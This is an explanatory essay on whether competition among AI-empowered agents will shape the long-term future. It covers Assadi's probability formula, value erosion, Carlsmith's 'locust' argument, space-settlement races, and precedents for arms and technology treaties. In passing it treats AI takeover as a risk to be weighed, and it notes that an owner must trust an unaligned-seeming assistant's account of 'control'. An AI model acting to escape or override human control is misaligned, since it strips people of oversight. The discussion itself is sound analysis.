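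Inspection involves a trade-off between transparency and security, as Dafoe (2022) describes in *AI Governance*. In Assadi's example, Russian microphones in the Pentagon would build trust but make the United States much weaker. Cryptography might help by letting a country prove one fact, such as how many weapons it has, without revealing where they are. Even so, Dafoe expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because computer chips have far more civilian uses than nuclear fuel and each improvement in AI may bring a further advantage, whereas a three-hundredth warhead adds little.

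General wealth might make conflict rarer and agreement easier, because a person with a billion dollars gains little from a second billion and has a great deal to lose in a fight. Assadi points out that this depends on human psychology, which may change. Agents that competition has selected for gathering resources might never feel they have enough. Moral views might also converge as people learn more, though he told his interviewer he doubts they will.

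### A strong advantage for defence

If nobody can successfully attack anyone else, a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because the ocean protected them from farmers, who had no ships that could reach them.

However, the rest of the world took up farming. The example shows that a strong defence can protect a small group from an evolutionary future, but not that it can prevent one for humanity as a whole. *The Future of Human Evolution* distinguishes dying out from holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, but treats both as disasters because either way most resources go to agents that waste them. Defence could protect most of the future only if it became strong before ruthless competitors had claimed most of the territory.

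Outer space might eventually provide such protection. The expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, and Assadi mentions the idea that distance might favour defenders sooner. Groups could compete hard until then and return to their own values once safe, but they would have to give up a great deal in the meantime, and those values would have to survive the competition.

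It is hard to predict whether AI will favour defence, partly because a defensive invention can make conquest easier. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it could threaten all the others without fear of retaliation. If every country could block them, the one with the best conventional army might be able to conquer the rest.

### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula for the smallest probability that a person can consistently give to an evolutionary future:

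P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of these)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government will arise, a 70% chance that strong coordination will also be missing in that case, and a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. This person should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 24.5% or more, assuming humanity survives and stays in control long enough for competition to decide the outcome. If there is a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the figure falls to 0.245 × 0.8 = 19.6%.

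These figures are minimums because each condition makes a chosen future possible without guaranteeing it. A world government might never try to steer the future, or might try and fail. If the chance of avoiding an evolutionary future is only 50% even when at least one condition holds, the probability of an evolutionary future rises from 24.5% to about 62%.

Under the formula, both very low and very high minimums require a lot of confidence. To put the minimum below 1%, someone who is equally sure of all three conditions has to give each one about a 79% chance of holding if the others have failed, even though the conditions depend on institutions and technologies that don't yet exist. A fatalist who wants the minimum above 90% has to be about 97% sure that each condition will fail. The fatalist can also argue that the conditions wouldn't work even if they held, but would then need evidence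 about how such institutions perform.

The later probabilities depend on the earlier ones because the failures may have common causes. If nobody can find hidden copies of AI agents, a world government and a treaty will both be less likely to work. Someone who thinks coordination has a 50% chance of failing in general, but a 70% chance without a world government, must use 70%. Using 50% would lower the final probability from 24.5% to 17.5%.

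The formula also omits the possibility that competition happens to produce a future people would have chosen, even though all three conditions fail and nobody can choose it. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he is mainly interested in whether choice is possible, but his definition concerns what people would have wanted. If such an outcome has a 10% chance, the minimum under his definition falls from 24.5% to about 22%.

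The three conditions also omit timing. A treaty that takes effect after competition has changed who holds power will protect the new values. Assadi also sets aside whether anyone could know enough to choose well over thousands of years.

### Value erosion

An evolutionary future could be a good one. Dafoe calls the bad case "value erosion", in which competition permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts from the common worry that developers in a race will cut corners on safety and extends it to anything people value that hinders competitive performance, such as privacy or equality. For example, Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for Congress included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

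In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, from *The Future of Human Evolution*, people who have become software hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their decisions, because doing these things themselves is less efficient. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society with no conscious beings left. Bostrom presents this as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out, not as a forecast.

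The usual objection is that competition and new technology have accompanied great improvements in human life. Dafoe replies that farming did not obviously make people better off, and that industry may have helped them because machines made workers more valuable. If AI replaces workers instead, competition may stop rewarding governments that treat people well, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the last two centuries, but it doesn't establish that the trend will reverse.

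The standard for avoiding value erosion is high. Assadi explains that a future can be good overall and still count as an existential catastrophe if it falls drastically short of the best that was possible. Many futures that people might deliberately choose would also fall that far short, so preventing competition from deciding the outcome would not be enough to avoid such a catastrophe.

### Whether to try

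Assadi has two reservations about trying to prevent value erosion. The first is that it may be intractable. He measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the probability if people do. The more someone believes that competition, rather than leaders' decisions, shapes history, the smaller they should expect this difference to be. But a small difference could still matter if most of the future's value depends on avoiding value erosion.

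Suppose a campaign raised the chance of a world government from 30% to 40% and left the other figures unchanged. The minimum would fall from 24.5% to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. If every condition that held also worked, and every evolutionary future eroded value, the campaign would have reduced the risk by 3.5 percentage points.

His other reservation is that a world government could become a lasting tyranny. Bostrom warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A bad singleton would have no rivals to replace it, a worry Hanson shares, and its people would have no refuge abroad and no foreign model for reform. Caplan argues that the lack of rivals would also make a tyranny more stable, because its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan attributes the end of past totalitarian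 regimes to military defeat or to successors who relaxed their predecessors' control. A world state would face no foreign armies, and the AI systems that could preserve a good government's aims could also solve a dictator's succession problem.

In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last another thousand. He adds that people who want countries to unite against global dangers should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses, but they matter a good deal for the decision.

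If the chance of a world government is 30% and the chance of a lasting world tyranny is 5%, one in six world governments would become a lasting tyranny. The campaign would then add about 1.7 points of tyranny risk and remove 3.5 points of value erosion, which is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about twice as bad as value erosion. If the chance of tyranny is 1%, that threshold rises to about ten times as bad. Assadi's formula can't settle whether the campaign is worthwhile, because a tyrant who imposes a plan on everyone also prevents an evolutionary future.

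Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. With the same illustrative figures, raising the chance of strong coordination from 30% to 40% would also remove 3.5 points of risk, without putting a single ruler in charge of the world. An alliance strong enough to enforce its rules on every member forever might still oppress them, but the members could at least start with an agreement that leaves most of their affairs alone.

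## Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can compete

Assadi thinks an agreement among rival powers may be more promising than a world government, but an agreement is possible only if each power prefers it to competing. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes rivals who would rather keep competing. He starts from the worry behind value erosion, which is that competition rewards power, not goodness, and could gradually eliminate consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak.

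Carlsmith is talking about the very long run. He also assumes that a good future depends on powerful agents trying to bring it about.

### Human workers and human values

Carlsmith thinks human workers will lose to AI in nearly every job once the technology is mature, and he dismisses the hope that everyone will still want human priests and poets. But he thinks human values need not lose too. He separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value.

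Most people today work for their own ends and their own welfare. AI could separate the work from the people whose ends and welfare it serves. Each person might have an assistant that earns money, fights if it has to, and brings back resources for that person to spend. Carlsmith finds this picture alien and doubts many of its details, but it shows how people could stop working without losing their influence over the future.

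For that to happen, somebody has to get the assistants to serve human values, which may put them at a disadvantage. Researchers call this disadvantage an alignment tax. Part of it is technical, since it is easier to train a system to maximize clicks than to do good. Carlsmith argues that even if engineers eliminated this part entirely, a second kind of tax would remain, which comes from the values themselves. A sales agent that values honesty can't exaggerate, while one that wants to fund hospitals can exaggerate as well as any rival and give the money away later.

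### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith thinks writers on competition often confuse two problems. One is the negative-sum contest, in which every side ends up worse off than under some alternative open to them all. For example, two countries that build huge arsenals out of fear of each other would both prefer that they each had a small one. Agreement is hard to reach in such cases, but nobody wants the bad outcome.

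A standard example is *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which Hanson (1998) considers what a wave of interstellar settlers would look like after a long period of selection. The settlers send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build a colony at each one and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights on a frontier that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light.

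If a colony launches N seeds and it takes A seeds for one to survive the trip, each colony leaves N/A successors on average. Hanson shows that the frontier settles on whatever behaviour gives the highest average speed while keeping N/A at 1 or more. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, which makes ten new colonies. Some colonies could launch earlier, with only 200 seeds. Two of those would survive, and their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Colonies at the front keep launching earlier until each leaves one successor on average, having given up all its other growth for speed.

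Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up rather than stay to build anything lasting.

They might all agree to go slower, but someone would have to enforce the agreement. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could catch cheats. In his mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that the resources needed to catch cheats rise roughly exponentially with how far ahead they have got. Either way, the agreement would probably have to be in place before the ships left.

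Settlers may also stop wanting an agreement if it takes too long to reach. Hanson assumes that their values differ or mutate, so those who would like to slow down gradually disappear from the front. Even if everyone regrets the race at first, the people at the front eventually value mainly whatever keeps them there, and they no longer regret it.

### Patient altruists

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early reply to this fear. He imagined one civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another that wants only to expand. The first civilization can also expand at nearly full speed and start devoting resources to welfare when it reaches the most distant galaxies it can. Its probes would have to carry the extra instructions, but they would already carry enormous amounts of data. Shulman guessed that the added load might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate,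 the first civilization would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time its rival had travelled ten billion light years.

Even that delay would eventually be fatal if space were endless, because the faster civilization would surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race has an end. Hanson agreed that the plan could work for settlers with a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person.

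The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the idea in general terms in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence the group can later use for whatever it wants.

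Christiano argued earlier that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Suppose two funds of equal size each earn 5% a year, and one spends enough on good works to cut its growth to 4%. After 200 years, that fund holds 13% of the total. If it had waited, it would hold half, all of which it could then spend on good works. Evolution gave animals selfish drives because they can't plan centuries ahead, and a human foundation's values drift because it has to hire people with values of their own. A machine that plans far ahead and copies its goals exactly would have neither problem.

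If Christiano is right, Hanson's prediction that descendants will value reproduction for its own sake does not follow, because those who want descendants as a means to something else could have just as many.

But some goals can't be put off. Someone who wants to feed people who are hungry now gains nothing from a fund that pays out in 200 years. Dai raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. Dai also argued that people who care less about the distant future than an AI does will give it a head start, that an assistant that defers to its owner will also defer to its owner's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

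Christiano replied that the owner didn't need to understand the strategy and could ask the assistant to make money and keep the owner in control of it. That seems right, though the owner then has to trust the assistant about what "in control" means. Christiano shared the worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it always holds.

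### Rivals with an advantage built in

Carlsmith's main counterexample to the assumption is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants only paperclips still has a reason to save some of a galaxy, since it needs the metal. A locust-like rival has no such reason, so it might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

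Suppose two civilizations each own 50 units of resources and are racing for an empty galaxy worth 100. Each can burn its resources to travel faster, and each gets a share of the galaxy proportional to the amount it burns.

| Situation | Altruists burn | Altruists win | Altruists end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree to burn nothing and split the galaxy | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Race against paperclip makers | 25 | 50 | 75 |
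| Race against locusts, who burn all 50 | 21 | 29 | 59 |
| Altruists copy the locusts | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Against the paperclip makers, burning 25 units is the best either side can do without an agreement, and both would gladly sign one. The locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources. Burning 21 units leaves the altruists best off after one race, but they fall behind in territory. Copying the locusts lets them keep up but leaves them nothing of their old home. Shulman would advise copying the locusts until there are no more galaxies to race for, then keeping the last ones. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the burning helps and how much of the universe is left at the end.

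Carlsmith lists several other ways good values might be a handicap. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that good agents would not accept even as a means. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he considers this a small sample of the political systems that might exist. Good agents may have fragile human bodies to protect. Some values may be easier to persuade people of. Agents that don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. And an agent that doesn't much care what its successors value can skip checking them.

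This last handicap poses a problem for Christiano's patient machine, because altruists would have to preserve their goals through a very long series of redesigns, while a rival that would accept any powerful successor could redesign itself recklessly.

Carlsmith admits that he is choosing which rivals to compare good values with. It would be surprising if good values could compete with every conceivable set of values, but the ones that would beat them may never arise. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. That is a problem for fatalists, who tend to assume that every path leads to the same winning type. But he thinks there is a steady pull towards locusts. An agent that wants money or power as a means may come to want it for its own sake, and may do better as a result. So real competitors could become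 partly locust-like long before any is fully so.

### How much locusts could take

Hanson's 1998 paper predicts a wildfire but doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources would burn. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out the physics and finds that speed soon stops being worth buying. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supposes that settlers turn a fraction f of their mass into probes and convert the rest into energy to launch them. If the conversion is perfect, the probes' speed is

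v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Settlers who burn half their mass reach 87% of light speed and take about 1,155,000 years to travel a million light years. If they burn 90%, the trip takes about 1,005,000 years. If they burn 99%, they save only another 5,000 years and have a tenth as much mass left for probes. Collisions with dust and gas limit the speed further.

Long trips also leave less room for selection. Hanson's settlers move between nearby oases for many generations, whereas Sandberg thinks a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every galaxy within reach. He concludes that his analysis does not support the view that settling space would waste significant resources.

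Some of his other results are less reassuring. When two groups start from the same place and can see what the other is doing, the richer group can send the same probes to the same targets a little faster and take everything. Altruists with 49% of the resources might then get nothing, although the strategy-stealing assumption implies that a group's influence should be in line with its size. The race becomes something like a lottery only when both sides reach the speed limit.

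Sandberg also warns that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once settlers are too far apart to enforce anything. Computing takes less energy in a colder universe, but locusts would be the least likely to wait for the universe to cool. He puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10^30.

The other common reply is that space favours the defender, so locusts could not take what someone else already holds. In a video recorded in March 2026, 80,000 Hours describes the researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies. A laser fired from 2.5 million light years away arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, so the target has had five million years to move by the time the laser arrives. A projectile can steer, but at 90% of light speed it gives the defender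 up to about a quarter of a million years' warning, and a small push is enough to make it miss. Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival. According to the passage from Millidge's essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), they must therefore carry braking fuel the whole way, then point a bright exhaust at the enemy for what may be thousands of years.

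One reader of Carlsmith's talk gives the defender an 80% chance of having the advantage, and infers that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. If that figure is right, the loss is too large to call modest. The same reader agrees that serious precautions would be needed if defence turned out to be weak, or as long as its strength was unknown.

The figure also covers only part of the problem. A strong defence protects settled galaxies, but locusts would have their advantage in the race for unsettled ones. A decent case that patient altruists would keep a fair share also needs Sandberg's result about speed. Another comment on the talk raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. If it can be triggered, a group with few resources might destroy everything, and strong defences would not help.

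These arguments also don't carry over to Earth. Millidge's defenders are safe because their enemies are millions of light years away, and the speed of light limits how fast Sandberg's racers can go. Firms and governments that compete through AI agents in the coming decades will be able to reach each other in a fraction of a second, and no known law of physics limits how much a firm can gain by dropping its scruples.

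### Keeping locusts from arising

Since locusts won't agree to restraint, the only remedy Carlsmith sees is to prevent them from arising or growing strong. People might ban the creation of agents with such values, or limit space settlement, reproduction, military build-up or technical progress. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

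Carlsmith is not sure that selection can be shut down. It acts on firms, ideas and perhaps the parts of a single mind, and it is unclear what stopping all of that would mean. A government would need great foresight to notice the drift towards locusts inside its own institutions. It would also have to let people learn and change their minds, or it would freeze the values it was meant to protect.

Even if control is possible, Carlsmith shares Caplan's and Hanson's fears that a world government could bring tyranny and stagnation. He worries less than Hanson about aliens because he guesses that life is too rare for any to be close enough to meet.

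He still concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least where locusts are involved. An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. Carlsmith more or less agreed, and said the true answer is sometimes boring.

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, which would leave good values at a disadvantage in open competition. Fatalism also requires that open competition be impossible to prevent, and he leaves that question unsettled.

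### What a locust world might contain

Before deciding how much control to risk, Carlsmith wants to know how bad the alternative would be. During the talk, he came to regret the word "locust" because it makes these agents sound like pests. He ended by reading Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", which is written in the voice of a weed.

Competitive agents would probably have to be very intelligent, enough to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, a locust world would be full of it. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. People see beauty in a gazelle that selection has shaped for speed, but he doesn't find missiles especially beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, though kindness to the weak might not. Such a world could at least be varied, more like an ecosystem than a universe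 of identical paperclips, but it would still have wars. He suggests that people might feel about it roughly as they feel about nature, which some admire and others find appalling.

Carlsmith still isn't persuaded that unrestrained competition is worth trying, because he thinks it could well be very bad. The possibility that the agents would be conscious doesn't settle the matter, since a universe of conscious agents who suffer would be worse than an empty one.

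How much control is worth risking depends heavily on how bad a locust world would be. Suppose locusts have a 20% chance of taking everything if nobody restrains them, and a locust world would be a quarter as good as the best alternative. The expected loss is 15% of the best alternative's value. A system of control that removed this danger but had a 20% chance of becoming a worthless tyranny would do more harm than good, because its expected loss is 20%. But if a locust world would be as bad as the best alternative is good, the expected loss from leaving locusts unrestrained is 40%, and the same system would be worth the risk.

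## Treaties and bans that held competition back

Preventing locusts from ever arising would require an enormously powerful system of control. But governments have held back particular technologies with much weaker means, and those cases count against the claim that global coordination always fails. Four worth examining are the ozone treaty, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons, and the refusal of nearly every country to allow genetically edited babies.

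### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 a group of mostly rich countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Every country eventually signed, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

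CFC production fell by more than 80% within a decade. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which services the treaty, reported that 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The Antarctic ozone hole is a noisier measure. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, mainly because of unusually strong polar winds. Ozone-destroying chlorine, a better measure, fell by about 15% between 1994 and early 2021, according to NOAA (2021), the American atmospheric agency.

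The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Montreal Protocol was an easy case because it did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate although all would gain if everyone cooperated. The United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had done so. American officials saw the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a bad deal for their country, and the United States rejected it.

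Suppose ten similar countries are each deciding whether to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. A country that cuts loses 10 units, and its cut gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 2 each. If all ten cut, each loses 10 and gains 20, but no country would cut alone. If the benefit to each were 12, every country would cut without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban goods made with them. If a country would lose 9 units of trade by staying out, it will join even when its own cut brings it only 2, because joining leaves it 8 worse off rather than 9.

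Another common explanation is that industry already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which held a quarter of the CFC market, patented a process in 1980 for making the leading alternative. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation offered DuPont more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable.

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this by counting patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and comparing them with patents on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. She estimates that the treaty then raised them by 135% to 400%, depending on the method. The rise was gradual, whereas patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty was signed if firms had been hiding finished inventions. So chemists already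 knew the molecules, but most of the work of making them usable came after the treaty, and that work made the later ban cheap enough to accept.

The worst known violation became public in 2018. Countries had reported no production of CFC-11 since 2010, yet global emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year to about 70,000. Researchers used measurements from monitoring stations in eastern Asia to trace much of the increase to two Chinese provinces. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, suggest that timely reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may have prevented a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

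Scientists could not locate the source of some of the extra emissions because the monitoring network has gaps. At their November 2026 meeting, governments agreed on a $695 million fund to help poorer countries comply, but not on how to run new monitoring stations. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material. Reimann (2026) estimates that 3.6% of these leak, compared with 0.5% in the reference case. MIT reports that the higher rate would delay ozone's return to its 1980 level from 2066 to 2073.

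### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke. Nine have them in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, only four countries have built their first bomb since 1970, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

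Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, since many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. The number of countries that began pursuing a bomb and then stopped is better evidence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and most ended without a weapon.

Nuclear weapons have great military value, so other factors must explain why these governments gave them up. For many, the protection of a nuclear ally was a partial substitute. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs in the 1970s, when both depended on it for their security. Bomb fuel is hard to make, and the plants that make it are large enough for inspectors and satellites to find. Some enforcement was violent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed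 Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that were already ahead. It commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, but they still have about 12,000 warheads between them. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because the countries and companies that most need restraint are the leaders.

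### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has close to 190 members and has never had inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers saw little use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and they didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative.

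The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

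Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft, saying it would expose commercial secrets without catching violators. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

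Nobody can measure this treaty's effect the way scientists measure chlorine, because nobody knows how many programmes exist now or how many there would have been without it. Shared revulsion has at least meant that no government will admit to having such weapons. But neither revulsion nor signing the treaty stopped a superpower from pursuing them when it thought they were useful and expected to keep them secret. Of the four records, this one gives the fatalist the most support.

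### Edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

No worldwide treaty forbade implanting edited human embryos. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 did, but it binds only about thirty countries. The US Congress had barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials of the procedure since 2015. The organizers of an international summit that year had called it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. After He Jiankui announced his experiment, scientists in China and abroad condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

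Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. No later births from edited embryos are publicly known. Pressure on this restraint has grown, however. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium.

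Assadi cites the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries as a sign that national policies are converging without a world government. But rules on cloning and embryo editing face little competitive pressure. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them, and any national advantage from either practice would take decades to appear.

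### Technologies that nobody pursued

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas describes technologies that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people had thought them inevitable. The United States gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of such restraint, many of which still need proper study.

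Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks economic forces are weaker than many assume, so people make real choices about technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also notes that nobody seriously tried to turn Fleming's 1928 observation about mould into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

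A list of successes can exaggerate how well restraint works. Some of these technologies may not have been worth having. For example, Maas attributes the early defeat of the electric car partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but a reader replied that poor batteries are a far likelier reason. Many of the cases also involve restraint in only one or two countries, which would slow a technology there without stopping it elsewhere. Maas argues that memory has the opposite bias, because everyone remembers the weapons that arms control failed to stop, while the weapons that nobody built are barely remembered.

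AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. One example is geoengineering, in this case using particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its potential benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked most of the research. Rick Korzekwa, who wrote it, acknowledges that it is often unclear who could have captured the gains. If a benefit is spread across the whole world, no one in particular has a strong incentive to pursue it, and he considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

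Selection bias therefore seriously weakens any estimate of how often restraint works. Ten successes would be impressive out of twelve attempts but discouraging out of two hundred, and nobody has counted the attempts. Even so, a single real success refutes the claim that coordination always fails. The ozone treaty is one, and the limits on nuclear weapons are at least a partial success, even though the temptation to compete was plainly strong.

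### How AI compares

The table gives a rough score for each condition that seems to have helped. Anyone who fills it in already knows how the four older cases turned out, so it is easy to find those conditions in the successful ones.

| Condition | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Edited children | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | Partly in 1987, later yes | For countries with nuclear allies | For nuclear powers | Mostly | No |
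| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | No | For chips, not for copies |
| Visible violations | Yes, after some years | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Low military value | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Shared revulsion | No | Against use | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Strong enforcement | Trade restrictions | Great powers | No | National laws | No |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons, because both have great military value and depend on things few can make. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments could use this bottleneck to limit the training of very large models, but it would do much less to prevent copying. Unlike a stolen bomb, a trained model is a file that can be copied, and its developer can't recall it once it is published.

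Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use is hard to hide, but neither reveals what the centre is running. Researchers have proposed chips that report their location or keep a record of their work, and inspections that would check those records without revealing trade secrets. No international agreement yet relies on any of these methods.

Diplomacy has made little progress in restraining competition over AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can limit what anyone builds. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the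 decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a real but very narrow promise. American controls on chip exports are much stronger, but they are meant to hold back a rival, and the United States accepts no matching limit on itself.

Norms may also be harder to establish than they were for geoengineering, where scientists could discourage research before many careers depended on it. AI already has a large industry, and its companies can keep much of the value they create.

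The scores could change if governments came to see advanced AI as a danger to whoever builds it. Grace observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. A government that values a decisive lead in AI at 100 units and losing control of its own system at minus 500 would rather not build the system if it put the chance of losing control above one in six. But if it expects a rival to build the same system anyway, and a disaster would hit everyone, stopping alone would not protect it. Cutting CFCs was different because each country's cut helped the ozone layer a little, whatever the others did.

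### How long restraint has to last

The fatalist's strongest reply is that these records cover only decades, while the claim about selection concerns thousands of years or more. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.007%. The nuclear treaty's 56 years are too short to establish a risk that low, since even with a 5% risk each year it would have had about a 6% chance of lasting this long.

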